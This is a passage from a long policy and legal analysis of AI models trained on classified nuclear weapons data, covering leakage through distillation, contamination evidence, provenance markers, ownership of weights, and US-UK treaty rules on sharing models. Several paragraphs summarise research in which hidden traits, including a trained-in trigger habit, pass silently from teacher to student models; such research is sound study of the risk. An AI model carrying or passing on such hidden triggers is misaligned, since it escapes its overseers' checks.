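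In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether a student model could learn an arbitrary numerical rule, which is more like a fitted relationship between physical quantities than a favourite animal is. They made a tiny neural network with random settings that turned four numbers into four others, so its rule existed nowhere else, and trained a teacher on 50,000 examples. A student with the same base model then trained on the teacher's word lists and its answers to everyday requests, from which the researchers had removed all digits and words related to the task. The student's predictions explained 38 per cent of the variation in the network's outputs, compared with 92 per cent for the teacher and 27 per cent for a simple linear formula fitted to the real examples.

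The student managed this only when it was trained to match the probabilities the teacher gave its 32 most likely next tokens. When the student was trained on the teacher's text alone, the figure fell to zero. Text alone was enough to improve letter counting, a skill the base model already had in a weaker form. Accuracy rose from 27.3 to 59.8 per cent, but a student with a different base model did not improve.

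Individual facts can leak through probabilities too. Behrens and Zdeborová (2025), in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, trained GPT-2 to memorise 6,000 random sequences, each paired at random with one of 1,000 labels. No amount of reasoning could recover a pairing. Students then trained on the teacher's probabilities for some of the sequences and had to guess the labels of the rest:

| Share of sequences the student saw | Unseen pairings it got right | By chance |
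|---|---|---|
| 20% | 21% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 52% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 65% | 0.1% |

A laboratory that shared a nuclear-trained model's full probabilities could therefore leak part of its most secret reports, even if it kept those reports out of every question it put to the model. However, the students saw sequences of the same kind as the hidden ones, which is very different from learning weapons data from word lists. Releasing only the text of the model's answers would withhold the probabilities these students relied on.

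The leak was much smaller with natural text. In *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026) trained a large teacher and a small student on the same million web passages, and also trained an ordinary model of the student's size for comparison. The teacher could complete 1,955 passages word for word that the ordinary model could not, and the student could complete 18 of those. Students trained on text generated by the teacher, rather than on its probabilities, picked up 2.7 times as many such passages, presumably because the teacher sometimes wrote the passage out in full.

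This result offers limited reassurance, because exact matches understate how much leaked. The student had also trained on the passages itself, so the test cannot measure what would reach a student that had never seen them. *Membership and Memorization in LLM Knowledge Distillation* (Zhang, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) found that all six distillation methods tested passed on some risk of exposing the teacher's private data, though the level of risk varied by method.

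### Why contamination would be hard to prove

Suppose that a commercial model gives an answer that matches a classified finding. How much this should worry an investigator depends on a ratio:

strength of evidence = P(answer, if contaminated) / P(answer, if clean)

If a contaminated model would give the right answer 90 per cent of the time and a clean one 45 per cent, the likelihood ratio is 2, and a right answer raises a 1 per cent probability of contamination to about 2 per cent. As models get better at physics, clean ones will work out more of the right answers from public sources, and the ratio will fall towards 1. A wrong answer can be better evidence of contamination. If a typist in 1962 swapped two digits in a secret report and the model gives the same swapped digits, its knowledge of physics does not explain the error.

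The company's training data might not settle the matter either. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) points out that models can infer a fact from documents that mention only its indirect consequences, so an investigator could search the whole training set without finding a sentence that states the secret. Asking the model is risky because typing the classified finding into a public chat service would disclose it. The investigator would have to ask vague questions or bring the model into a classified environment, as NNSA did with Claude.

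### Markers, records and one-way links

A laboratory could make contamination easier to prove by planting marker texts in its archive. A marker might be a harmless sentence containing a random serial number, such as 48213907. A model that had not been exposed to the marker would have one chance in 100 million of guessing the number. Even if a model doesn't reproduce the number, an investigator can compare the probability the model gives it with the probabilities for 999 numbers that nobody planted. The real number would rank first by chance once in 1,000 times, and three separate markers would all rank first once in a billion. If the laboratory put different markers in the logs, the adapter's training set and the synthetic data, the investigator could also see which route had leaked.

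Failing to find a marker in a commercial model is weak evidence that no classified material reached it. Borkar and colleagues found that models most readily memorise predictable text, and a random serial number is unpredictable. The laboratory would have to repeat the number many times for a model to memorise it, and a company that removes duplicates from its training data might remove those repeats. The marker would also be lost if someone passed on the secret in their own words. A false technical fact might survive rewording, but an engineer could believe it, so markers belong in trivial administrative details.

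A laboratory could also use a harmless habit as a marker, training it into its own model and watching for it in others, although this would probably work only on models with the same base. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher model to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Students trained only on the teacher's number lists answered 23.5 per cent of such prompts in French, and no others. The researchers were studying how misbehaviour spreads and did not test the habit as a marker.

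Developers can also search training data for hidden traits. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) presents a method that finds and removes them without harming the student model's performance. Its tests used animal preferences, but a classified measurement might leave a very different trace in the data, or none.

Provenance records would list, for each dataset, who or what wrote it, on which network, and, if a model wrote it, that model's base and training data. A checksum would tie each record to the exact file. The laboratory could then apply the inheritance rule to text from a nuclear-trained model, and to any model trained on that text, until a reviewer releases the text. Good records would also be a company's best defence against a false accusation. They cannot cover everything, because pretraining data includes web pages that nobody can trace to a particular person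 or model.

Engineers can connect to the classified network through a data diode, a link with a light transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. If the transmitter is on the company's side, the company can deliver new models and fixes, but no data can come back through the link. The receiver cannot confirm that a file arrived, so the sender transmits each file several times and the receiver uses checksums to find an intact copy.

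Laboratories still need to send some things out, such as test verdicts, code fixes and unclassified papers, and these need a separate channel with human reviewers. Lee got secret files through such a channel by declaring them unclassified. A stricter version would require a second person's approval and accept only documents short enough to read in full, which would exclude model weights, adapters and tables of probabilities.

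## Who owns the trained weights: contracts, licences and the Atomic Energy Act

For about six months in 1979, a court order stopped *The Progressive* from publishing Howard Morland's article on the hydrogen bomb. Officials controlled who could read the article, but the copyright stayed in private hands. Ownership is more complicated for a model trained on nuclear weapons data, because the data and the model can have different owners. The government might own every document in the training set and a company might own the base model, but access to the trained weights would depend on their classification rather than on either kind of ownership.

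The public announcements about o3 on Venado describe its uses and safety reviews but not who owns the copy or how long the laboratory may keep it. These questions are likely to become more pressing. *Genesis Mission Models Team*, an April 2026 fact sheet from the Department of Energy (DOE), lists frontier reasoning models tuned by DOE and NNSA among the planned products, though it does not mention classified data.

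### Six parts of one model

Suppose a company licenses a closed base model to a weapons laboratory, and the contractor that runs the laboratory trains an adapter on Restricted Data. One weight in the base model is 0.500, and the adapter adds 0.013. After an engineer merges the two, that weight is 0.513. Anyone who hands over the merged weight hands over both the company's contribution and the laboratory's.

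| Part | Who could probably claim it | Main rule | Classified? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base weights | The company | Trade secret law and the licence | Not as delivered |
| Training data | The government, except for suppliers' own documents | Data-rights clause in the laboratory's contract | Yes |
| Adapter | The government, unless a project agreement gives it to someone else | The same clause, or the agreement | Probably |
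| Merged weights | The company for the base, the government for the changes | The licence and the laboratory's contract together | Probably |
| Outputs | The government | The laboratory's contract | If they contain Restricted Data |
| Know-how | Whoever developed it, though the government may own inventions | Trade secret law and the Atomic Energy Act | In part |

The parties can change most of the second column by contract, but not the last column, because no contract between a company and a laboratory can declassify Restricted Data.

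### The laboratory's contract

DOE's laboratory contracts normally include a data-rights clause, section 970.5227-2 of the federal acquisition rules. Brookhaven National Laboratory, which does open science rather than weapons work, names it as the starting point for its rights in Genesis Mission projects. Under the clause, the government owns the technical data and software that a contractor first produces under the contract. The contractor can ask for permission to claim copyright in software, but the government then keeps a permanent, free licence. The clause does not mention model weights, but they would probably count as technical data or software, so without another agreement the government would have a good claim to the adapter.

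The archive is less simple because the government may not own everything in it. For example, the laboratory may have borrowed drawings of a part that a supplier developed with its own money. The government usually holds such documents as "limited rights data". The standard notice in DOE's *Sample Other Transaction Agreements for DE-FOA-0003612* (2026), a set of contract templates for the Genesis Mission, forbids disclosure outside the government without the owner's permission, with exceptions for support contractors and for evaluation. If the laboratory trains on those drawings, the weights may contain the supplier's trade secrets as well as classified information. Giving the model to another company could then breach the supplier's rights, even if everyone there had a Q clearance.

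Commercial and nuclear secrecy also last for different lengths of time. Fermilab's *FFDG Prime Contract*, under which a contractor runs the particle physics laboratory, has a Genesis data clause that lets participants keep new project data confidential for up to five years unless DOE or NNSA authorises otherwise. Restricted Data has no such limit. The commercial protection on an adapter could therefore expire while the adapter was still classified.

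### Copyright and trade secrets

American copyright law protects only works by human authors. Engineers choose a model's training data and design, but a program sets the weights, so it is doubtful whether the weights have enough human authorship for copyright. If they do not, a company has to rely on contracts and trade secret law to stop people copying its model.

Trade secret law suits closed weights well. It protects information that is valuable because others do not have it, as long as the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The Department of Energy reminds its employees that these protections apply when they use generative AI, and cites the statute that makes it a crime for federal officials to disclose companies' trade secrets without authority. Weights lose trade secret protection once a company publishes them, so Meta can control Llama only through its licence and any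 copyright it has.

The authorship problem also applies to a model's outputs. The department applies its existing ownership rules to content that people generate with AI. Federal employees' official work has no American copyright, but most scientists at the weapons laboratories work for contractors, so contracts determine who owns any copyright in their work. In practice, copyright in a classified report is worth little because nobody can sell the report.

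### Patents under the Atomic Energy Act

The U.S. Atomic Energy Act has a chapter on patents and inventions. Section 151 forbids patents on inventions useful solely in atomic weapons and denies patent holders any rights over the use of their inventions in such weapons. Anyone who makes an invention useful in a weapon or in producing nuclear material must report it to the government within 180 days, unless they file a patent application first.

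The Act defines an atomic weapon as a device that uses atomic energy, so a language model is not itself an atomic weapon. A new training method would also rarely be useful *solely* in weapons, since it would work on unrelated data too. Section 151 therefore probably would not stop a company from patenting the method. Whether the company could enforce that patent against a laboratory that used the method to design warheads is less clear. The government could argue that this counts as use in a weapon, and the company could reply that the laboratory used the method in a computer.

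Section 152 matters more to a supplier. The government automatically owns any invention useful in producing or using special nuclear material or atomic energy if someone made or conceived it under a contract or other arrangement for the department's benefit. This applies even when the department pays nothing, so a company that lends its model for free is not necessarily exempt. If one of its engineers invents a better way to train models on badly scanned reports while helping the laboratory, a broad reading of "useful" could give the government ownership of an invention with a large commercial market. A sensible company would ask for a waiver before sending the engineer.

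Section 152 lets the department waive its claim, and Part 725 of the federal regulations (eCFR, *Title 10*) already does so for inventions that result from access to Restricted Data under a permit. In return, companies with permits give up any claim for damages if a secrecy order blocks their patent. Companies working on isotope separation must also offer licences at reasonable royalties, report to the department every quarter and usually pay $25,000 for the more detailed information.

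Because these permits exclude weapons data, a company training a model on such data would have to negotiate its own waiver. The existing waiver shows that the department has been willing to let private companies profit from inventions based on nuclear secrets, at least on the civil side. These provisions don't determine who owns the weights, because they cover inventions and a file of weights is not an invention.

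### Federal purchasing terms

The White House budget office's April 2025 memorandum M-25-22 directs agencies to settle ownership and intellectual property rights when they buy AI. Contracts must permanently prohibit suppliers from using non-public agency data, or the resulting outputs, to train publicly or commercially available models without the agency's explicit consent. The ban does not prevent an agency from having a private copy trained for its own use. The memorandum exempts AI that is part of a national security system, which would normally include a model on a classified weapons network.

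The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many agencies buy through, wrote its own clause under M-25-22 (*GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions*, 2026). The clause's ownership terms went through three versions.

The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), introduced "custom development", which includes modifying or customising a model. A model fine-tuned under the contract would belong to the government, according to Jenner & Block's *AI for GSA Contractors*. The contractor would keep the base model, according to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026). This rule is clear for an adapter but much less so for merged weights, because the government would own a file full of numbers that still belong to the contractor.

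In June, GSA asked for comments on a revised draft of its AI contract clause. PilieroMazza (2026) reported that the draft kept government ownership of custom developments but narrowed the government's licence to the contractor's other material, and that it barred contractors from training on government data. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes new protection for contractors' existing "Background Data". The contractors' trade association PSC (2026) welcomed these changes but still wanted narrower ownership provisions.

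GSA issued the final version at the end of September, and it took effect on 19 October as a "class deviation". Will (2026) explains in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that a class deviation remains policy until GSA withdraws it or turns it into a formal rule. She mentions no change to the ownership of custom developments, so the June position may well have survived. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, Background Data now also covers intellectual property that a contractor develops independently of the contract. The clause overrides conflicting terms of service.

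The final version also introduces "Government Usage Context", meaning records generated by the government's use of the model that reveal how the government works or what it is doing. This comes closest to protecting the know-how in the example. A supplier's log of which documents its model struggled with could reveal a laboratory's priorities even if it quoted none of the documents. But the definition covers only records, and a supplier's engineer can remember the same information without writing it down.

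GSA's clause applies when the government itself buys a language model under a contract that includes the clause. It does not automatically cover a laboratory contractor that licenses a model through its own subcontract. GSA's terms are therefore more useful as a sign of what the government wants than as a guide to who owns the weights of a nuclear-trained model.

Engadget reports that under the Pentagon's plan for military copies of commercial models, the department would be the only owner of the training data. The plan, as reported, does not specify who would own the trained copies.

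### Genesis Mission terms and NNSA's budget

The Genesis Mission order of 24 November 2025 also left ownership unsettled. It directed the Secretary of Energy to establish clear policies on ownership, licensing, trade secrets and commercialisation, including for discoveries from AI-directed experiments. That month, DOE (2025) asked companies which invention and data rights the government, laboratories and developers should have.

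Its model contracts of March 2026 offer three choices for fine-tuned weights:

- **Option A:** the party that develops the weights owns them, subject to the licence for the base model.
- **Option B:** the parties own the weights jointly, again subject to licences for what each brought to the project.
- **Option C:** the laboratory owns the architecture and training code, while the company owns the task-specific weights. Each licenses its part to the other for government purposes and for the project.

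Under Option C, the company would own weights trained on Restricted Data that its staff could not lawfully open without clearances and a need-to-know. The drafters evidently had open science in mind, since DOE forbids the parties to share classified data without explicit written authorisation. That exception allows classified projects, but the ownership options are not designed for them.

Merged weights cause problems under all three. The March terms give DOE and the laboratory a permanent, irrevocable licence to use models developed in the project. They also bar either party from using the other's "background" material, which includes the base model, after the project without a separate licence. A lawyer can apply both rules when the adapter and the base model are separate files. If merging them changes a base weight from 0.500 to 0.513, however, the laboratory would have a permanent right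 to use the new value but no continuing right to use the base value it incorporates.

These templates are a starting point for negotiation. In July, DOE issued a revised set, *Sample OT and Project Agreements for DE FOA 0003612* (2026), which instructs recipients to keep classified information out of their reports. Companies can also negotiate the wider Genesis partnership agreements. One start-up's chief executive told FedScoop that the company "went back and forth" with the department to customise its memorandum of understanding.

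NNSA has less freedom in what it buys. In the defence act for 2026, Congress limited the agency's money for AI research, applications and computing hardware to its nuclear security missions. The restriction is now in the U.S. Code and also applies to later years. NNSA can pay for a model that helps with warheads or with monitoring proliferation. It would find it harder to justify contributing to a general-purpose base model that a company also planned to sell commercially, unless the laboratories needed that model for their own work.

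### How the two sides could get stuck

The merged model could start to make strange mistakes in its calculations. The company knows the base model best, but most of its engineers cannot examine the merged weights because they are now probably Restricted Data. The laboratory could ask a rival company with cleared staff to repair the model, but the licence probably forbids giving the weights to a competitor.

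The company cannot easily check how the laboratory uses its model. The licence might bar the laboratory from distilling the model into another one, but an auditor would have to search classified training logs to find out whether it had. If the company withdrew its permission, it could not simply take back the laboratory's copy.

The government may own an adapter that works with only one supplier's model. That supplier could raise its price at renewal because the laboratory would otherwise have to repeat the training and testing. M-25-22 tells agencies to guard against such dependence, but a weapons laboratory would have to write the protections into its own contract.

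Clearances make the deadlock less severe, because a few of OpenAI's cleared researchers could inspect the model inside the laboratory. But they could not explain a classified fault to uncleared colleagues, and the company's lawyers might have to settle a dispute over a model that only a few of its employees had seen.

### Licences, open models, adapters and buyouts

The most direct solution is a licence that lasts as long as the classified copy. It would have to let the laboratory modify and merge the weights, move them to another weapons laboratory, and hire any cleared contractor to maintain them. It should also survive the company's sale or bankruptcy. Under the Genesis templates, however, rights and access end if DOE decides that a bankruptcy creates an unmanageable risk of transferring project data to a country such as China. That rule makes sense for a company's copy, but the laboratory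 would need an exception for its own. The company would want payment for giving up future renewals, although the price might be modest because language models go out of date quickly.

An open base model largely removes the conflict over trade secrets. Anyone can download the original, so a laboratory can let several cleared contractors work on its version. In a call for partners, DOE asked organisations to provide open-weight models that it could fine-tune, and to be transparent about where the models' training data came from.

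Open models can still carry licence conditions. The Chandler team used Llama 3, and Meta's licence for it says that, as between the user and Meta, the user owns any modifications they make. But Meta can end the licence if the user breaks its terms, and the user must then delete the Llama material. Meta's acceptable use policy bars military and nuclear applications, but in November 2024 Meta announced that American national security agencies and their contractors could use Llama. The laboratories presumably rely on that permission.

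The original Llama 3 licence also forbade using the model's outputs to improve a different family of language models, which would have blocked the team from distilling a Llama-based Chandler into Nemotron. Meta dropped that restriction in version 3.1, but still requires anyone who distributes a model built on Llama to start the model's name with "Llama". Three laboratories run by separate contractors are sharing a Llama-based model called Chandler, so they may have decided that sharing it among themselves is not distribution, or Meta may have agreed to other terms.

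GSA's final clause is also stricter about open-weight models than about fully open ones, which publish their training data and code as well. Will explains that a contractor need not pass GSA's requirements on foreign control down to the developer of a fully open model, but that this exception does not cover a developer that publishes only the weights. An executive at Nvidia, which makes Nemotron, had argued that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". That is surely right for a model trained on nuclear weapons data, since the developer of a free model may never know that a laboratory downloaded it.

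Adapters divide ownership most clearly. The company keeps the base model, the government owns the adapter, and engineers never merge the two into a permanent file. The laboratory can return to the unmodified base for work that a rival or an uncleared engineer needs to see. But an adapter for one base is useless with another, so the laboratory remains largely dependent on its supplier. Adapters therefore work best with a long licence or an open base.

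In a buyout, the government would pay for full rights to one version of the base model, which it could then give to any cleared contractor without asking the company's permission. The company would be unlikely to want to sell exclusive rights to a model it still offered to millions of customers, so the government would more likely buy an unrestricted copy. If negotiations failed, federal law would give the government some leverage. A patent or copyright owner generally cannot get a court order to stop the government, or a contractor acting with its consent, from using the invention or work, and can only sue for compensation. That rule does not cover trade secrets, though a company could argue that the government had taken its property and owed it payment. None of this would compel the company's engineers to help, and without their help a laboratory that had the weights might still struggle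 to maintain a frontier model.

Whichever arrangement it chooses, the laboratory should keep the cleaned training set, the test questions and the exact settings of each run. The Genesis templates already require the parties to keep logs detailed enough to reproduce their results. With those records, the laboratory can train a rival's base model if its supplier becomes too expensive or refuses to continue. The Chandler team made a similar change when it started with Llama and later trained Nemotron. Retraining takes computer time but doesn't require permission to use the old weights.

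## Sharing a nuclear-trained model with allies: the US-UK Mutual Defence Agreement

Even if the United States government owned every part of a nuclear-trained model, it could not freely give an ally a copy. The US Code's *Policy of Commission* permits it to exchange Restricted Data with other nations only as Section 144 of the Atomic Energy Act allows. Britain has the widest access, through the 1958 Mutual Defence Agreement, a treaty with the United States. Its drafters had documents, weapon parts and uranium in mind, so how it applies to a trained model is a matter of interpretation.

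### Sections 123 and 144

Section 144, which appears in the US Code's *Access to Restricted Data*, has four main routes for sharing:

| Route | Who can receive the data | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| 144(a) | Other nations | Civil reactors, production of nuclear material, health and safety, but nothing on designing or making weapons |
| 144(b) | Other nations and regional defence organisations | Whatever is necessary for defence plans, training, judging enemies' nuclear capabilities and developing compatible delivery systems |
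| 144(c) | Nations that have made substantial progress in weapons development; for military reactors, other nations too | Nuclear weapons, including design; military reactors |
| 144(d) | Other nations | Accounting for weapons and nuclear material, treaty verification, classification standards |

Only Section 144(c) lets the United States help another country design and build better nuclear weapons. The data must be necessary to improve that country's ability to design or build them, and the country must already have made "substantial progress in the development of atomic weapons", a phrase the section does not define. An ally that has never built a nuclear weapon does not meet this condition. It can receive some design information under Section 144(b), but only as much as the four military purposes that section lists require.

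Each route requires an agreement for cooperation under Section 123, which is printed in the US Code's *Effect of international arrangements*. For military cooperation, the Secretary of Energy or the Secretary of Defense submits a draft to the President. The other country must guarantee that it will not pass Restricted Data to unauthorised people, or outside its jurisdiction or control, without American consent. The President must then determine in writing that the agreement will promote American security and will not pose an unreasonable risk to it. Congress has 60 days of continuous session to block the agreement by joint resolution, which the President can veto.

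Congress reviews the agreement, not each exchange under it. The President has delegated the decisions under Sections 144(b) and 144(c) to the two secretaries. If an existing agreement covered the subject, a department could probably send a model abroad without another congressional review, even if the weights contained more information than decades of earlier exchanges.

### How the agreement with Britain works

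On 2 July 1958, Congress added the route for sharing weapon design information, and the two governments signed their treaty the next day. Britain had tested its first atomic weapon in 1952, and the treaty's preamble duly records that both countries had made "substantial progress" (*Agreement for co-operation on the uses of atomic energy*, United Nations Treaty Series, 1959).

In the current text, the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Agreement between the Government of the United Kingdom*, Article II still sets two rules for sharing information. The governments jointly decide what information is necessary for defence planning, training, studying enemies, delivery systems and military reactors. For weapon design, the government that holds the information consults the other, then decides whether sharing it is necessary to improve the other's weapons. The government sharing the information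 can also restrict which categories of people may see it.

Most of the scientific exchange is between the three American weapons laboratories and Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE), according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The Mutual Defense Agreement*. Joint working groups each handle one subject, and a minister's list in Hansard (2003), the record of the British Parliament, has 12 of them, including warhead physics, nuclear materials and "Computational Technology". But when Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles American warheads, hosted a workshop with AWE on high explosives, a manager there said that earlier groups had "only slightly touched on explosive manufacturing". Sandia Lab News' *Working across the pond* (2023) describes AWE employees who work at Sandia on exchange assignments.

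Joe Pitt-Rashid, a Ministry of Defence official, told the House of Lords International Agreements Committee that the treaty saves Britain a lot of money, though he could not put a figure on it (*Amendments to the UK-US mutual defence agreement*, 2024). He also said that more materials and goods flow into Britain than out. Salisbury CND's *Briefing on US-UK Mutual Defence Agreement* (2024) cites a count of 955 non-nuclear weapon parts that the United States sent between 2020 and 2023. In return, the United States gets a second group of weapons scientists to challenge its work.

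Public documents show that the two countries cooperate on computing for weapons work, but not that they share a language model. The US Department of Energy's *The U.S.-U.K. Mutual Defense Agreement* (2024) lists modelling and modern information technology among the priorities and does not mention AI. Morgan Lewis' *Advancing Transatlantic Nuclear Collaboration* (2025) reports that in September 2025 the two governments agreed on joint AI research between their science agencies, including the Department of Energy. That agreement reveals little about AWE's work with the laboratories, because AWE is a weapons establishment, not a science agency.

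### The 2024 amendment

Until 2024, the treaty's article on transfers of materials and equipment had an expiry date, which the governments kept extending. An amendment signed in July 2024 removed the date and took effect on 14 November, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *The United States and the United Kingdom amend the Mutual Defense Agreement* (2024). The expiry date had never applied to Article II, which covers information. Under the 1958 text, either government can end Article II on a year's notice, but only at the end of a five-year term. If later amendments did not change that clause, the current term ends in August 2028.

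Pitt-Rashid called many of the changes to the treaty "housekeeping" until a committee member pressed him to withdraw the word. Without an expiry date, Parliament no longer has a regular occasion to examine the treaty. The committee recommended that the government report to Parliament instead, according to UK Defence Journal's *Lords urge AUKUS expansion to Canada, Japan, South Korea*. Such a report would be a natural place to disclose whether the exchanges had come to include trained models.

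### NATO, France and Australia

NATO marks the American and British nuclear information it receives "ATOMAL". The agreement covering this information, published on the Dutch government website Overheid.nl (1965), allows the United States to share information for the same four purposes as Section 144(b). The United States decides what is necessary, and within each member state only people who need the information for a NATO mission may have it. A model that helped officers plan might qualify if its nuclear training data came only from material approved for that purpose. If it had also learned warhead design, it would not qualify, even if the officers promised to ask only about planning, because NATO would still hold the design information in the weights.

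France has had nuclear weapons since 1960, so it would presumably pass the "substantial progress" test, but it appears to lack an agreement as broad as Britain's. *Mutual Defense and NATO*, a history of the period, lists France among six countries that signed more restricted agreements within a year of the British one. When the Lords committee asked about American cooperation with France today, Pitt-Rashid said he believed there was some high-level collaboration and "some form of dialogue". To give France a weapons model, a President would probably have to send a new or amended agreement to Congress.

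Australia has no nuclear weapons, but it may receive Restricted Data on naval propulsion for its planned nuclear-powered submarines, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AUKUS Nuclear Cooperation*. If a laboratory trained one model on data about both submarine reactors and warheads, Australia could lawfully receive some of the information in the model but not its weights.

### Approving a model by subject

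An official can send AWE 200 approved reports and withhold the 201st, but cannot withhold what a model learned from that one report when sharing the model's weights. Suppose a laboratory trained a model on 15,000 reports, of which 14,000 deal with subjects the United States has agreed to share. To approve sharing the weights, the official would have to decide either that the other 1,000 reports were also necessary to improve British weapons, or that nobody could recover anything important in those reports from the model. The reconstruction experiments suggest that it would be hard to show that nobody could.

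The United States might not be free to share its whole archive, which probably contains British reports after nearly 70 years of exchanges. Under Article VII, it cannot pass these reports to a third country unless Britain agrees or has already shared them with that country. NATO might therefore need British permission to use a model trained on the whole American archive. AWE would have the same problem if it trained a model on confidential French information. French officials made 16 visits to Aldermaston, AWE's main site, between November 1992 and October 1996 (Hansard, 1997), but the figures do not show what information they exchanged.

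The treaty has a rule for nuclear material that loses its identity when mixed. If Britain mixes American uranium with its own, it can use the mixture for another purpose as long as it keeps an equivalent amount for the purpose the two countries agreed on. This works because one kilogram of uranium can replace another of the same quality. The rule can't be used to separate American knowledge from British knowledge in a model's weights, because secrets aren't interchangeable in this way.

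### Information or equipment

A model's weights fit the treaty's definition of classified information well, because it includes data, materials, services and "any other matter" with a high enough security marking. The treaty defines equipment as an instrument, apparatus or facility, so a computer built to run the model might count, but the file of weights probably would not.

Whether officials classify a weapons model as equipment or information matters because the treaty has different transfer rules for each. Outside naval propulsion, it lets Britain send military equipment to the United States, but it lists only materials and non-nuclear weapon parts for transfer to Britain. Officials might therefore have no clear way to send Britain a model classified as equipment, whereas they could use Article II for one classified as information, subject to its test of whether the recipient needs it.

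Under either label, the recipient is responsible for how it uses what it receives, and the sender does not guarantee that the material is accurate or complete. The lack of a guarantee is a greater risk with a model than with a report, because a model's answers are harder to check.

### Answering British questions from an American machine

The laboratories could keep the model in the United States and let AWE send it questions. The law would still apply, because an answer that contains Restricted Data communicates that data. But Britain would receive only the answers, whereas sharing the weights would give it everything that could ever be recovered from them.

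The United States would also keep more control if it provided access to the model instead of sending the weights. It could limit the subjects the model covered, log its answers, correct it or end the service. If the United States sent the weights and the treaty later ended, Britain would have to keep protecting them, but the 2024 amendment does not require either side to return information. Even if Britain agreed to delete the weights, the United States would have to trust that no copy remained.

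Over time, the difference between sharing answers and sharing weights could shrink. If AWE's staff asked 1,000 questions on each of 250 working days a year, and the average answer was 300 tokens long, AWE would receive

1,000 × 300 × 250 = 75 million tokens a year

In two years, the model's answers would match the 150 million tokens that Sandia first contributed to Chandler. Many answers would repeat each other, but AWE could still use them to train its own model by distillation. An agreement on access should therefore specify whether Britain may train on the answers, and perhaps cap their number.

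Britain's questions to the model would also reveal information to the United States. If AWE's engineers repeatedly asked about one type of component, anyone reading the American logs could guess where the British warhead programme was having trouble. Britain would want its own rules on who could read those logs and whether the laboratories could train on them.

### Joint training

If AWE and one American laboratory trained a model together by federated averaging, as the three American laboratories did with Chandler, each could use the average and its own trained weights to calculate the other's weights exactly. Secure aggregation would not prevent this, because it still reveals the average. If all three American laboratories took part separately, AWE could still calculate their combined contribution.

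Neither AWE nor the Americans would receive the other's reports, but each would have a model trained on them. Both governments should therefore approve the exchange as if each were sending its trained weights to the other.

The governments would also have to settle who owned the trained model. Under the treaty, if AWE uses American information to make an invention, it must transfer any US rights it owns in that invention to the American government, but it keeps a free licence for government and defence use. The same applies in reverse. Trained weights are not obviously an invention, so the governments would probably need a separate agreement on them, which the treaty allows. If they disagreed about how to apply the treaty, they could only consult each other, as the Ministry of Defence's *Explanatory Memorandum on the Amendment to the Agreement* confirms.

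### The company's consent and export rules

If the model is built on a company's closed base model, the laboratory would normally need the company's permission to send the merged weights abroad. It could instead send only an adapter, and AWE could get the base model under its own contract. Britain should check the licence carefully, because since 2024 each country has waived all claims against the other, except contract claims, over the use of what it receives. If the company sued AWE, Britain might not be able to recover the cost from the United States.

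Export controls are a separate constraint. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Amendment to the Agreement between the Government of the United Kingdom* (2024) adds export-controlled technical data and technology to what the two countries can exchange. But each government must still follow its own laws, and the sender must apply its "internal processes" to every exchange. The treaty therefore does not provide a general exemption from export licensing, and a commercial base model might need a licence even if it contained no nuclear secrets.

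### Options for giving Britain access

| Option | What Britain receives | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| American staff put British questions to the model and review its answers | Reviewed answers | Slow, and the staff see the questions |
| AWE queries an American machine directly | Answers on approved subjects | A filter has to catch everything outside those subjects |
| The laboratories train a separate model on documents approved for Britain | Weights or an adapter | Officials have to select the documents first |
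| AWE trains its own model on approved American documents | The documents, and a model that AWE controls | The United States cannot easily see what the model does with them |
| The two countries train a model jointly | The shared model, and probably the other side's weights | Each side has to approve sharing what its documents taught the model |
| The United States sends its full model | Everything recoverable from the weights | Every subject needs approval, and nobody can guarantee the file's return |

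A separate model trained on documents approved for Britain fits the existing rules best, because officials can apply them to each document before training. It would know less than the full American model, but AWE could send questions on more sensitive subjects to American staff. Officials would still have to check the approved documents for classification by compilation. They would also need to train a different model for Australia or NATO, because neither is allowed to receive everything that Britain can.

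## Whether a trained model could be declassified: document review and attempts to remove knowledge

A model that Britain or NATO could lawfully use would still be classified. The Department of Energy would have to declassify it before anyone could publish it or an engineer without a clearance could repair it.

### Section 142

Section 142 of the Atomic Energy Act, in the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, requires the department to determine from time to time which Restricted Data it can publish "without undue risk to the common defense and security", and then to declassify that data. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, officials weigh whether the information would help another country or a terrorist group get a weapon, whether knowledgeable people already know it, and whether publication would benefit the public or save the government money.

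If the data is mainly about the military use of nuclear weapons, the Energy and Defense departments must agree to declassify it, and if they cannot agree, the President decides. Moving the data into the Formerly Restricted Data category would not make it possible to publish a model, because that category is still classified. Since 2013 the two departments have been able to return weapon design information to the Restricted Data category if the original reason for moving it has weakened.

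Under the same regulations, Restricted Data stays classified even if it is old or has leaked, although a credible leak may prompt the department to reconsider. Anyone may propose that the department declassify a piece of information, but the public cannot demand a review of documents that contain only technical designs of nuclear weapons. A model trained on design reports might well be exempt from such demands too.

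The regulations use "declassification" for two different decisions. An official can decide that a piece of information no longer needs protection, or that a particular document no longer contains or reveals anything classified. The first decision applies everywhere the information appears, including inside a model. For the second, a reviewer has to read the document and remove anything still classified before releasing it, but a reviewer can't read a model's weights to find classified information or cut it out of them.

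### Laser fusion and the Kyl-Lott reviews

In laser fusion, lasers compress a tiny capsule of fuel until its atomic nuclei fuse. Much of this research was Restricted Data because it overlaps with the physics of hydrogen bombs. In December 1993, as part of Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary's openness initiative, the Department of Energy declassified most of it but kept the parts closest to weapons secret. Scientists abroad were already publishing similar work.

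The laboratories could then publish new papers on the open topics, but an old report that covered both open and secret topics still needed a review. A model trained in 1990 on every laser fusion report would have needed a review for the same reason, but nobody could have cut out the secret parts.

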